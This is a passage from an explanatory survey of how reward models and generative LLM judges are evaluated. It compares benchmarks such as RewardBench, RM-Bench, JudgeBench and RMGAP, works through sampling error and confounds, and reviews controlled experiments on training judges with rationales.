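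*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest of the six benchmarks for new prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with pairs. A small subset called Ties has prompts with many acceptable answers. For example, if a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a preference model should rate "red" and "green" above any wrong answer without strongly favouring either.

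The labels in these four benchmarks mostly record whether a response is correct, safe or follows instructions, so they measure little about taste. RMB covers more ordinary requests, with 25,845 instances in 49 scenarios according to *RM-R1* (2025), but its labels come from GPT-4 ratings that people checked. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) is the only one of the six with a large set of ordinary users' choices. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced it with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. One part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and the other pairs right and wrong answers to five standard tests.

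| Benchmark | Size | Response writers | Source of labels | Main change for a model trained on everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Many models, some people | Known errors, ratings and differences in model strength, with human checks | Prompts and writers |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 20 models, some people | Agreement between language models, programs, majority votes and manual checks | Prompts |
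| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Mainly GPT-4o | Unit tests, known answers and human checks | Style of the responses |
| RMB | 25,845 instances | Language models | GPT-4 ratings, with human checks | Range of prompts |
| PPE | 18,593 prompts | Language models | User votes; known answers | Preferences (user votes); prompts (known answers) |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | GPT-4o | Known answers | Difficulty of the prompts |

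Scores depend heavily on the source of the labels. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Qwen3-8B, with no extra training as a judge, scored 81.6% on RewardBench but 63.8% on PPE's user votes. Part of that gap probably reflects disagreement among the voters.

### Out-of-distribution relative to what?

Whether a benchmark is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of 40,476 human-labelled pairs. More than half of its prompts come from WildChat, which also supplied the prompts for RMB and most of those for RewardBench 2. The RewardBench 2 prompts would therefore be new to a model trained on this set, but mostly of a familiar kind.

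On JudgeBench, the same model would face all three changes. Most of the questions come from exams and competitions. GPT-4o, which wrote the answers, was not among the 17 models that wrote responses for HelpSteer3-Preference. The labels depend only on correctness, whereas the HelpSteer3 annotators were told to consider comments and coding style. Those instructions may be why a scalar model trained only on the code pairs did poorly on code in both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. A single JudgeBench score can't show how much each change contributed.

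Developers check for overlap by searching two datasets for shared strings of words, or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each prompt. Exact matching misses reworded copies. In the pool of 4,275 prompts collected for RMGAP, a newer benchmark discussed below, exact matching found 712 duplicates, and embeddings found 192 more among the rest.

Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 prompts with twenty tests commonly used to evaluate chatbots and ensured that none overlapped. This supports their claim that RewardBench 2 scores predict results on those tests for reasons other than shared prompts. However, a given reward model may still have trained on similar prompts, and checking this requires access to its training data. Outsiders don't have that access for commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a high score may reflect transfer,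 familiarity with similar prompts, or both.

### The case against RewardBench

Much of the evidence for transfer, including the judge's lead in *GRAM*, comes from RewardBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that this benchmark is no longer relevant for evaluating the best recent reward models, for three reasons.

The mathematics pairs contain a formatting artefact. The preferred answers appear inside a LaTeX box command, while the rejected answers follow a heading that reads "# Answer", so a preference model could learn to pick the boxed answer without checking the mathematics. The 447 mathematics pairs make up half of the reasoning score, or one eighth of the average over the four main sections. If every pair had the artefact, a model that otherwise guessed could gain about six points on that average.

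They also object that GPT-4 determined the labels for some of the difficult chat pairs. Several popular training sets, including UltraFeedback, also use GPT-4's judgments. A model trained on one of those sets could do well by reproducing GPT-4's tendencies, including favouring its own responses. These pairs would then test the model on the same preferences it was trained on.

The best models exceed 95% accuracy on the benchmark's 2,985 pairs. At 95%, a model gets about 150 pairs wrong, and some of those pairs may be mislabeled. Further gains could come from learning the benchmark's quirks.

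Wang, Zeng and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since they were presenting models that set records on the two benchmarks they recommended instead. But Malik and colleagues, whose team includes several of RewardBench's original developers, found supporting evidence. Scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for other groups' released models than for models Malik's team had trained itself. The team took this as a sign that developers may have tuned models to the old version. The average model also scored about 20 points lower on the new one.

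Given these flaws, a lead on RewardBench is weak evidence of transfer unless it also appears on a benchmark without them. The objections do not show that the artefacts favour generative judges over scalar models, since a scalar model can learn to detect a LaTeX box just as easily.

### How large a difference has to be

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark contains only a sample of the comparisons that its designers could have included. If a model's accuracy is *p* on *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is

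$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is plus or minus 1.4 points on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, 4.2 points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, and 12 points on JudgeBench's 42 programming pairs.

Most benchmarks report an average over sections, which increases the margin of error because small sections count as much as large ones. On RewardBench, 358 chat pairs carry the same weight as 1,431 reasoning pairs.

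| Benchmark | Items | Margin at 80%, all items pooled | Margin at 80%, sections weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (four main sections) | 2,985 | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 4.2 points | not used |

The RM-Bench figures are upper bounds because they count each prompt once. The benchmark's nine comparisons per prompt add some information, but much less than nine separate prompts would. The RewardBench 2 figures treat the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy, so they are approximate.

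When two models judge the same response pairs, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 20% of pairs and the models are about equally accurate, the margin is 1.6 points on RewardBench and 4.7 points on JudgeBench. The best scalar and generative models that Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained differ by 1.4 points on JudgeBench, or five pairs, when each generative verdict uses a single sample.

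### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of designs must use the same base model, labelled pairs and number of sampled verdicts for each, and must test every pair in both response orders. Leaderboards of released models rarely meet any of these conditions.

Changing only the base model can shift scores by as much as the differences that people attribute to architecture. Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models on the same mixture of preference data and varied only the model they started from. The reward model scored 64.9% on RewardBench 2 when it started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and 72.8% when it started from Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model.

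Training data can matter just as much on particular skills. With the instruction-tuned Llama as the base, a model trained on one dataset scored 76.2% on the subset that tests whether a response stays on topic, and a model trained on another scored 92.3%. On factual accuracy, the first dataset gave the higher score, 75.4% against 62.5%. If one dataset had been used to train a scalar model and the other to train a judge, the result would have looked like a difference between the two designs.

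Evaluators can also sample several judgments from a generative judge and combine them by voting or averaging, whereas a scalar model returns the same scores each time it is run on the same pair. Wang, Zeng and colleagues gained 3.5 points on JudgeBench by averaging 32 sampled scores, and they estimate that even a single written judgment takes over 100 times the computation of a scalar score. A comparison should therefore report the judge's accuracy from one sample. Results from combined judgments are still useful if the comparison reports the computation used and allows the scalar model a comparable amount, for example by averaging several separately trained reward models.

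JudgeBench tests each pair in both response orders, which tends to lower a judge's score. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders, or picks it in one and declares a tie in the other. A judge that guesses independently between A and B each time will score 25%, while a scalar model that guesses will score 50%, since order doesn't affect it. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order, with independent errors, will score 64%. The rule is reasonable for deciding which system to trust, but it means that a judge's score combines its ability to recognise the better response with its resistance to changes in order. Scores from a single order therefore aren't comparable with scores from both.

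Scoring procedures differ in smaller ways too. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each generative model and reported the better result. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 and sets aside another 500 cases for developing its method, so its scores cover only part of the benchmark.

### What leaderboards of released models show

Without these controls, the ranking of scalar and generative models has depended heavily on which models were available. On the 2024 RewardBench leaderboard (Lambert et al.), the best open scalar model scored 89.0%, while Llama 3 70B Instruct, a general model prompted to judge, scored 75.4%. On RewardBench 2 in 2025, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored highest at 84.1%, followed by a 72-billion-parameter generative judge at 82.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. The top two models are about one margin of error apart, and they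 differ in size, base model and training data.

By September 2026, general models had passed all of these scores. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two scores per judge on each benchmark, and on RewardBench 2 both lie between 88.9% and 94.7% for seven recent models, including Kimi-K3 and Gemma 4 31B. This is most likely because the underlying models improved, although the benchmark has been public for a year and may also have entered their training data. The same seven models agree with UltraFeedback's preference labels only 77% to 81% of the time, so their lead is much smaller where the labels record preferences.

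The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of two designs. Liu and colleagues found that implicit reward models did better than their scalar counterparts on RM-Bench, but Lambert and colleagues found that implicit models generalised poorly to older sets of human preferences. Mathematics and code make up more than half of RM-Bench's prompts, so the disagreement fits the results of Razin and colleagues, whose chat-trained implicit models did best on those subjects.

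### RMGAP: four styles and many paraphrases

In most benchmarks, one response counts as better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tests whether a preference model changes its choice when the user wants something different. It has 1,097 instances: 397 in chat, 253 in writing, 225 in reasoning and 222 in safety.

Each instance starts from an existing prompt. A language model writes four responses that should agree in content but differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A second language model call then writes a new prompt for each response, describing a situation in which that response fits best. In one instance, the responses explain the meaning of armed robbery. A user preparing legal documents should get the terse, formal definition, while a user planning a workshop for teenagers should get the long, conversational explanation. With two paraphrases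 of each new prompt, there are 12 prompts per instance and 13,164 in total.

The label is the response the prompt was written for. Two language models reviewed the responses and prompts, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of the instances. Zhou and Li acknowledge that synthetic text may lack the variety of real requests. The benchmark is also a limited test of preferences, because each prompt describes what the user needs. A model can succeed by reading the request carefully, without predicting an unstated taste or the choices of a new group of labellers.

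RMGAP's count of "24 models" refers to configurations: eight scalar models, two implicit reward models, and 14 generative entries that come from only five language models. Zhou and Li measured pairwise accuracy, the share of prompts for which the right response beat all three others, and the share of cases in which three paraphrases produced exactly the same ranking. The table shows a selection.

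| Model | How it scores responses | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of "YES" | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ranks all four | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |
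| Qwen3-235B | Score from 1 to 10 | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The best scalar model outperformed every generative model of comparable size and matched a model with about 30 times as many parameters. Zhou and Li conclude that scalar models offer the best balance of accuracy and consistency. They also report that generative models do much worse on writing, perhaps because the writing responses are long. The drop appears in some models but not in Qwen3-8B, whose yes-or-no accuracy was 62.8% on writing and 63.0% on reasoning. On reasoning, Qwen3-235B beat the best scalar model by almost five points.

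The appendices show that RMGAP's generative entries are general-purpose chat models, and Zhou and Li describe no training on preference labels to make them judges. The prompts ask only for "YES" or "NO", a number, or a ranking, and those for numbers and rankings forbid any extra text, so none of these entries writes a rationale before its verdict. Two of the 14 entries score a response by its own probability instead of stating a verdict. RMGAP therefore compares trained scalar models with chat models not trained as judges, and provides no evidence about generative preference models trained on self-generated data.

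The scoring method also has a larger effect than the choice between scalar and generative models. With the same weights, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.8% when Zhou and Li used its probability of "YES" and 43.8% when they asked for a score from 1 to 10. The lower figure is below chance because whole-number scores often tie, and a tie counts as an error. A judge that ties on 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest would score 30%, which is what Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored. The ranking method's low consistency may also be an artefact, because Zhou and Li shuffle the four responses before showing them to the model. If the order changes between paraphrases, a different ranking may come from the new order rather than the new wording.

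The untrained judges did surprisingly well given these handicaps. Qwen3-8B, asked only whether each response was good, reached 67.1%, ahead of five of the eight scalar models. The best scalar model's name indicates that it is also built on Qwen3-8B, so these two results are RMGAP's closest comparison on the same base. Preference training and a scalar output together added about 2.8 points over the yes-or-no question, which required no preference labels for this purpose. RMGAP does not include Qwen3-8B trained on the same labelled pairs to write its verdict, either with or without a rationale.

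## Controlled experiments on transfer to new prompts

In controlled experiments, unlike on leaderboards, researchers train every design from the same base model on the same labels. The claim that judges trained on their own rationales transfer better comes largely from one such experiment, which Mahan and colleagues published in October 2024.

### The GenRM study

Mahan and colleagues call their approach GenRM, for generative reward model, and built every model on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one group of models on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, and another on UltraInteract, a dataset of multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic. Each group included a scalar reward model, PairRM (a reward model that takes both responses as input together), an answer-only judge and several reasoning judges. They trained the plain STaR judge only on its own rationales with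 the right verdict, and the STaR-DPO judge also on those with the wrong verdict. At test time, they sampled 32 rationales per pair from each reasoning judge and took the majority verdict.

The table shows the results for UltraFeedback.

| Model | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, answer only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained model, written rationale | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% |
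| Scalar reward model | 73–74% | below 78.9% |
| Answer-only judge | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| STaR judge | 67.4% | close to the untrained judge |
| STaR-DPO judge | 73.9% | 81.9% |

(The paper has two RewardBench scores for the untrained reasoning judge and doesn't reconcile them.)

The STaR-DPO judge only matched the scalar model on familiar pairs. On RewardBench it beat the answer-only judge by 3.0 points, mostly because of safety, where it scored 91.0% and the best model without rationales scored 81.8%. Safety makes up about a quarter of the RewardBench average, so it accounts for at least 2.3 of the 3.0 points. Mahan and colleagues found that reasoning-based approaches generally scored high on safety, so some of the lead may reflect what Llama had already learned about refusing requests.

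Mahan and colleagues report that taking 32 votes also helped, adding 3.8 points on RewardBench after UltraFeedback training. If that figure applies to the STaR-DPO judge, it would score about 78% with a single rationale, slightly less than the answer-only judge, which takes far less compute to run.

On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the scalar model scored higher than the STaR-DPO judge (about 94% versus 90.2%), but the judge scored higher on RewardBench.

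| Model trained on UltraInteract | RewardBench reasoning | Other RewardBench categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained reasoning judge) | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Scalar reward model | below 50% | below 78.0% |
| Answer-only judge | 70.8% | below 78.0% |
| STaR-DPO judge | 87.2% | 75.0% |

A scalar model that scores below chance has learned a pattern that tends to be wrong on the new pairs, since reversing its choices would raise its accuracy. The largest advantage in the paper's summary, 45%, probably comes from this comparison, which would put the scalar model at about 42%. The formatting artefact in RewardBench's mathematics pairs could produce such a score if the model had learned to rate boxed answers lower, but this is conjecture. Whatever the cause, a 45-point lead over a model that scores below chance is poor evidence of how large the lead would be over a scalar model that works.

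### How much of the advantage came from self-training

Without any training, Llama scored 60.6% on RewardBench when answering immediately. Letting it write rationales and vote raised this by 14.6 or 17.2 points, depending on which score for the untrained judge is right. Self-training on UltraFeedback then added 6.7 or 4.1 points to reach 81.9%. Roughly two thirds to four fifths of the total improvement therefore came from better prompting, without any preference labels from this experiment.

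Labels improved the answer-only judge much more, by 18.3 points. After training on 61,000 labelled pairs, it scored about as well as the reasoning judge had before training. In this experiment, written reasoning and preference labels therefore partly substituted for each other.

Self-training looks better on reasoning when the judges are trained on UltraInteract. The STaR-DPO judge beat the trained answer-only judge by 16.4 points. The untrained reasoning judge was already 5.8 points ahead, which leaves 10.6 points attributable to self-training. This is the study's best evidence that training on self-generated rationales can teach a judge something that transfers to different problems.

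But the same training lowered the judge's score in the other categories by 3 points. If all four RewardBench categories count equally, the trained judge beats the untrained one by only 0.4 points. If every pair counts equally, the gain is about 3.5 points, because nearly half the pairs are in the reasoning category. The training would therefore help a developer who wants a judge for mathematics and code, but make little difference to one who wants a general judge.

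The UltraFeedback results are also weaker evidence about human preferences than the paper's framing suggests, because the labels came from GPT-4, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues note is only 86.0% accurate on RewardBench. The 73.9% in the table is agreement with GPT-4, and part of the "transfer" to RewardBench may be too. The use of GPT-4 labels affects every design in the experiment, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But because of it, we can't tell from this experiment whether the judge learned what people prefer.

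### Whose rationales the judge learns from

The plain STaR judge and the STaR-DPO judge started from the same model and labels, but only the STaR-DPO judge improved. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the STaR judge scored 67.4%, slightly below the untrained model. Mahan and colleagues therefore tried rationales from other sources. Raychev and colleagues later found that STaR barely changed a Qwen3 judge's performance.

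The rationale writer first received the correct verdict as a hint, as in the rationalisation step of STaR. A judge trained to imitate these rationales matched the STaR-DPO judge on held-out pairs from both datasets. On RewardBench it did worse than the untrained model, again after both kinds of training. A developer with only the held-out scores would have judged the two methods equal.

Mahan and colleagues suspect that the hinted rationales were off-policy, meaning the judge was unlikely to have written them itself. It could reproduce them on familiar pairs, but on new pairs it wrote something else and had little practice at drawing conclusions from it. The results also fit a second explanation. A writer who knows the verdict can favour the right response from the first sentence without working anything out. A judge that imitates such rationales has to pick a winner before it reasons, so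 it is effectively an answer-only judge that also writes a justification. That would explain why its scores on familiar pairs resembled those of an answer-only judge.

They also varied the source of the first batch of rationales for a plain STaR judge. After the first round, the judge generated its own data, except in one run that used GPT-4's rationales throughout.

| Source of first batch | Round | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench |
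|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 1 | 68.6% | 77.3% |
| | 2 | 67.7% | 77.6% |
| | 3 | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 70.5% | 77.1% |
| | 2 | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| | 3 | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 62.9% | 69.6% |
| | 2 | 68.6% | 75.6% |
| | 3 | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 throughout | – | 62.6% | 70.5% |

The GPT-4 rows support the off-policy explanation. Training on GPT-4's rationales made the judge worse at first, but it recovered once it trained on its own rationales. It ended with the highest scores of any judge in the table, so the most successful version of plain STaR began with text from a much stronger model.

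The Llama 70B results are an exception. This judge also switched to its own rationales after the first round, which should have helped, but its RewardBench score fell by almost 14 points, to 63.4%. Mahan and colleagues call this "somewhat worse generalization", which seems mild for such a large drop, and their explanation doesn't account for it. Perhaps the larger model's rationales contained a pattern that was harmless on UltraFeedback, and each round of self-training strengthened it. The drop could also be an accident of training, since there was only one run per source. The held-out score fell by less than a point, so it didn't reveal the drop on RewardBench.

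### Why the right verdict is a weak filter

STaR relies on the label to separate good rationales from bad ones, and a label with two possible values can't do this well. The earlier calculation, in which 43% of the kept rationales were lucky guesses, generalises. If sound rationales always lead to the right verdict and unsound ones do so half the time, then a judge with accuracy *a* has a share of lucky guesses among its kept rationales of

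$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

At the untrained judge's 67.8% accuracy on UltraFeedback, that is 48% of the training data. At 90% accuracy it would be 11%, so the filter works best when the judge is already accurate.

Noise alone doesn't explain why the STaR judge failed to improve at all. In this simple model, filtering still raises the share of sound rationales from 36% to 52%, and a judge that wrote sound rationales 52% of the time would be right on 76% of pairs. Whether the judge can reach that accuracy depends on how the sound rationales are distributed. If it sometimes reasons well and sometimes badly about the same pair, training on the filtered rationales can make it reason well more often. If it reasons well about some pairs and only guesses on others, the filtered data contains no sound rationales for the second group, so training reinforces what the judge already does on the first group and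 its lucky guesses on the second. The flat result for plain STaR looks more like this second case.

DPO makes better use of the same samples because it also trains the judge against rationales that end in the wrong verdict. Under the same assumptions, all of these rationales are unsound, while only half of those that end in the right verdict are sound, so training against the former gives a cleaner signal than training towards the latter.

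Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often real judges reach the right verdict for bad reasons. They used the HelpSteer3 validation set, where annotators explained their preferences in writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro decide whether each judge's critique made the same main points as the annotators' explanation. Among correct verdicts, the critique did not match the explanation in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained by reinforcement learning. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, as assumed in the simple model. Correct answers with faulty reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number.

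One of their examples is about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both responses factually correct and prefers response A for its clearer structure. The human annotator also preferred A, but because response B contained historical errors. Rewarding the judge for the correct verdict would reinforce its preference for clear structure, which would make it less accurate on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench.

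These percentages probably overstate the number of bad critiques. HelpSteer3 annotators wrote only one or two sentences, so a critique could be counted as bad for making a valid point that they left out. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked their measure against 49 critiques that they had labelled themselves. Gemini was right on 92% of these critiques when it compared them with the annotators' main points, but on only 73% when asked directly whether they were correct. Gemini's lower accuracy without a human explanation matters for plans to have models supervise their own reasoning.

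They then used the comparison in training. With GRPO, a judge received no reward for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if its critique also matched the human explanation. From about the 70th training step onwards, two base models did better with the bonus than without it. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the experiment shows that the bonus improves learning but not whether it improves transfer. The method also needs more human input, since someone has to write an explanation for each pair. To reduce this work, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model on a small set of explanations to predict the bonus for the other pairs, and they report results comparable to using human explanations for every pair.

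### A training objective that grades the verdict

Human explanations are one way to get a finer signal than right or wrong. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, get one from the judge's own probabilities. Their method, BTPO, shows the judge one response at a time. The judge writes a thought *o* about the response *y*, and then a follow-up question asks whether the response is good. The score *p* is the average probability of "Yes" over all the thoughts that the judge might write, and a Bradley-Terry formula compares the chosen response with the rejected one:

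$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\frac{p^+}{p^++p^-},\qquad p=\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\pi(\text{Yes}\mid y,o)\big]$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, and its gradient is

$$-\frac{p^-}{p^++p^-}\big(\nabla\log p^+-\nabla\log p^-\big)$$

The fraction in front is the probability that the judge currently assigns to the wrong preference. If the scores are 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.2 for the rejected one, the fraction is 0.25. If the scores are reversed, it is 0.75, so the pair has three times as much influence when the judge gets it wrong. Within a pair, each thought counts in proportion to the "Yes" probability that follows it. A thought followed by a less confident "Yes" has less effect than one followed by a more confident "Yes", whereas a reward of 0 or 1 would treat them alike.

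Feng and colleagues compared five designs on four base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained separately on three sets of pairs: about 20,000 on helpfulness and harmlessness, 14,000 on following complex instructions, and 16,000 on mathematics. Each judge gave one verdict, without voting. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four base models.

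| Design | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 67.9% | 59.5% | 79.6% |
| Answer-only judge (in the style of *GRAM*) | 68.0% | 51.0% | 75.2% |
| Reasoning judge, GRPO, both responses together | 63.6% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| Reasoning judge, GRPO, one response at a time | 57.2% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Reasoning judge, BTPO | 70.4% | 61.4% | 84.7% |

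BTPO beat the scalar model in all twelve combinations of base model and task, though some margins are within sampling error. The GRPO judges lost to the scalar model in all twelve, often by a lot. Feng and colleagues conclude that treating preference modelling as an ordinary generation task and applying standard reinforcement learning "can harm generalization". The word "generalization" may be misleading here, because each test set covers the same task as its training set, and the GRPO judges failed to learn that task in the first place.

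Feng and colleagues' scores in mathematics are suspiciously low. Their GRPO judge built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.2%, while Mahan and colleagues got 76.6% on RewardBench reasoning from the same base model with no training, though with 32 votes. Feng and colleagues raised any score below 50% to 50%, and they say such scores usually come from answers in the wrong format. To check whether their GRPO judges had suffered from the lack of a warm-up on good examples, they tested the released version of RM-R1, which had one. It scored only 55.0% in mathematics, and 55.9% after further training on their data. This supports their case, but a problem with prompts or answer formats could have affected RM-R1 too. The comparison is good evidence that outcome-only reinforcement learning is fragile, but weaker evidence about what it can do when carefully tuned.

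Their ablations are more informative about rationales. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, they gave a scalar model thoughts that the untrained Llama had written about each response, which changed accuracy by less than a percentage point on every task. BTPO, which trains the thoughts as well as the score, gained between 1.3 and 4.4 points over the plain scalar model. In this setting, then, rationales helped little unless they were trained. Removing the weight on badly judged pairs lowered BTPO's accuracy in mathematics from 81.6% to 62.1%, so the form of the objective mattered more than whether the model had a rationale.

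On the instruction-following task, three of the four answer-only judges, which read both responses together, scored between 50.0% and 50.4%. This complicates the idea from the theory of transfer that the answer-only judge in *GRAM* may have led because it compared responses directly. Feng and colleagues suggest that inputs containing two responses are rarer in pretraining data, and that judging two responses at once is harder.

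### Long rationales and where the reasoning comes from

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning judges work better with one long rationale than with many short ones. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same 6,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference for every design. QwQ-32B, a larger model already trained to reason at length, wrote ten rationales for each pair. They kept the longest one that reached the right verdict, trained the Llama model to imitate it, and then applied GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts. For comparison, they trained judges on short rationales, some written by the human annotators and some by QwQ.

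| Model | HelpSteer2 (familiar) | HelpSteer3 (moderate shift) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 67.5% | 65.3% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 75.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Short human rationales | 81.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Short QwQ rationales | 76.1% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| Long QwQ rationales, imitation only | 74.9% | 71.5% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
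| Long QwQ rationales, then GRPO | 81.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 75.1% |

The judges with short rationales transferred no better than the scalar model to HelpSteer3 or RM-Bench, so writing a rationale is evidently not enough by itself to improve transfer. Human rationales, which are expensive to collect, raised scores on familiar pairs by almost five points more than QwQ's short ones did, but this advantage disappeared on HelpSteer3.

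Long rationales raised scores on the two benchmarks furthest from the training data. Extra computation can't explain the gain. With 16 votes, the judge trained on short QwQ rationales wrote about 6,300 tokens per RM-Bench pair and scored 68.6%, while the final Think-RM judge wrote about 1,800 tokens and scored 75.1%.

Imitating QwQ produced nearly all the improvement on RewardBench and RM-Bench. GRPO, the stage in which the judge learned from its own rationales, added 0.9 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other, but almost seven points on familiar pairs. The transfer in this experiment therefore came mostly from a stronger model's reasoning, while self-generated data helped the judge fit the preferences it was trained on.

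Wang, Zeng and colleagues also found that success depended on the starting model. They failed to train a generative judge by reinforcement learning from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, but succeeded with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a related model that had already learned to reason before answering. They conclude that the approach needs such a model. One failed attempt can't prove this, but it is consistent with the weak GRPO results of Feng and colleagues, who also started from chat models without a warm-up.

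The generative judge's Nemotron base also confounds the comparison with the scalar models, which were built on the 70-billion-parameter chat model. Trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference, the generative judge scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench with a single verdict, against 78.5% and 68.9% for the scalar model. Trained on the English subsets alone, the generative judge led by 2.9 points on RM-Bench and trailed by 0.3 on JudgeBench. The labels were identical in each comparison, but the generative judge started with reasoning skills that the scalar model's base lacked. A scalar model built on the Nemotron base would have shown how much of the lead comes from the generative design.

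### A scalar score that reads the rationale

A model that writes a rationale usually writes a verdict too, but a developer can keep the rationale and replace the written verdict with a number. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with LatentRM in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. A generator writes criteria, evaluates each response and scores it out of ten. A second copy of the language model, with a scalar output layer, reads this text and produces the final rewards from its hidden representation just before each written score.

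Both parts learn from the same quantity. If *z* is the rationale and *y* the correct ranking of the responses, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

The scalar part learns to rank correctly given a rationale, and the generator learns to write rationales that improve the ranking. This objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the hidden-variable sum from the theory of reasoning judges. Suppose two rationales are equally likely, and the correct ranking has probability 0.9 given one and 0.3 given the other. The logarithm of the average probability is −0.51, while the bound, which averages the logarithms, is −0.65. The bound therefore penalises a generator whose rationales vary widely in usefulness, even when the average probability of the correct ranking is high.

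Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM and three comparison models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 43,201 examples of chat, mathematics, code and safety. The comparison models were a scalar model, a generative judge that learned from its own rationales by reinforcement learning, and a "multitask" system in which the generator was rewarded for its own written scores while the scalar part trained alongside it. They measured performance on familiar data with Kendall's τ, which, when there are no ties, is the share of response pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly.

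| Model | Familiar data (τ) | RM-Bench | PPE, known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generative judge | 0.50 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Scalar reward model | 0.67 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Trained generative judge | 0.59 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Multitask system | 0.71 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.71 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Lee and colleagues found that the scalar model clearly beat the trained generative judge on familiar data, as it did in the UltraInteract experiment. The generative judge led by 5.6 points on RM-Bench. On PPE's pairs of right and wrong answers, reinforcement learning made the generative judge worse than it had been before training, and it finished behind the scalar model. Taken alone, the two benchmarks would lead to opposite conclusions about whether generative judges transfer better.

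Both systems that combined a rationale with a scalar output beat the scalar model and the generative judge in every column of the table. Much of the benefit seems to come from the rationale, and stating the verdict as text seems to lose some of it. Lee and colleagues found that LatentRM's scalar part often ranked responses correctly when the generator's written scores were wrong, so it was not just copying those scores.

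The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the rationale, because the plain scalar model saw one response at a time while the other systems read all the candidates together. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so the 0.2-point gap between LatentRM and the multitask system on PPE is too small to interpret. The gap of more than six points between either of them and the scalar model is harder to attribute to chance.

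### Mathematics accounts for most of the lead

Three of these studies report RM-Bench results by subject. The table gives the accuracy of the trained reasoning judge minus that of the scalar model trained on the same labels, in percentage points.

| Study | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, long rationales with GRPO | +5.3 | +12.8 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues, all subsets, different base models | +0.1 | +8.7 | +8.9 | −0.8 |
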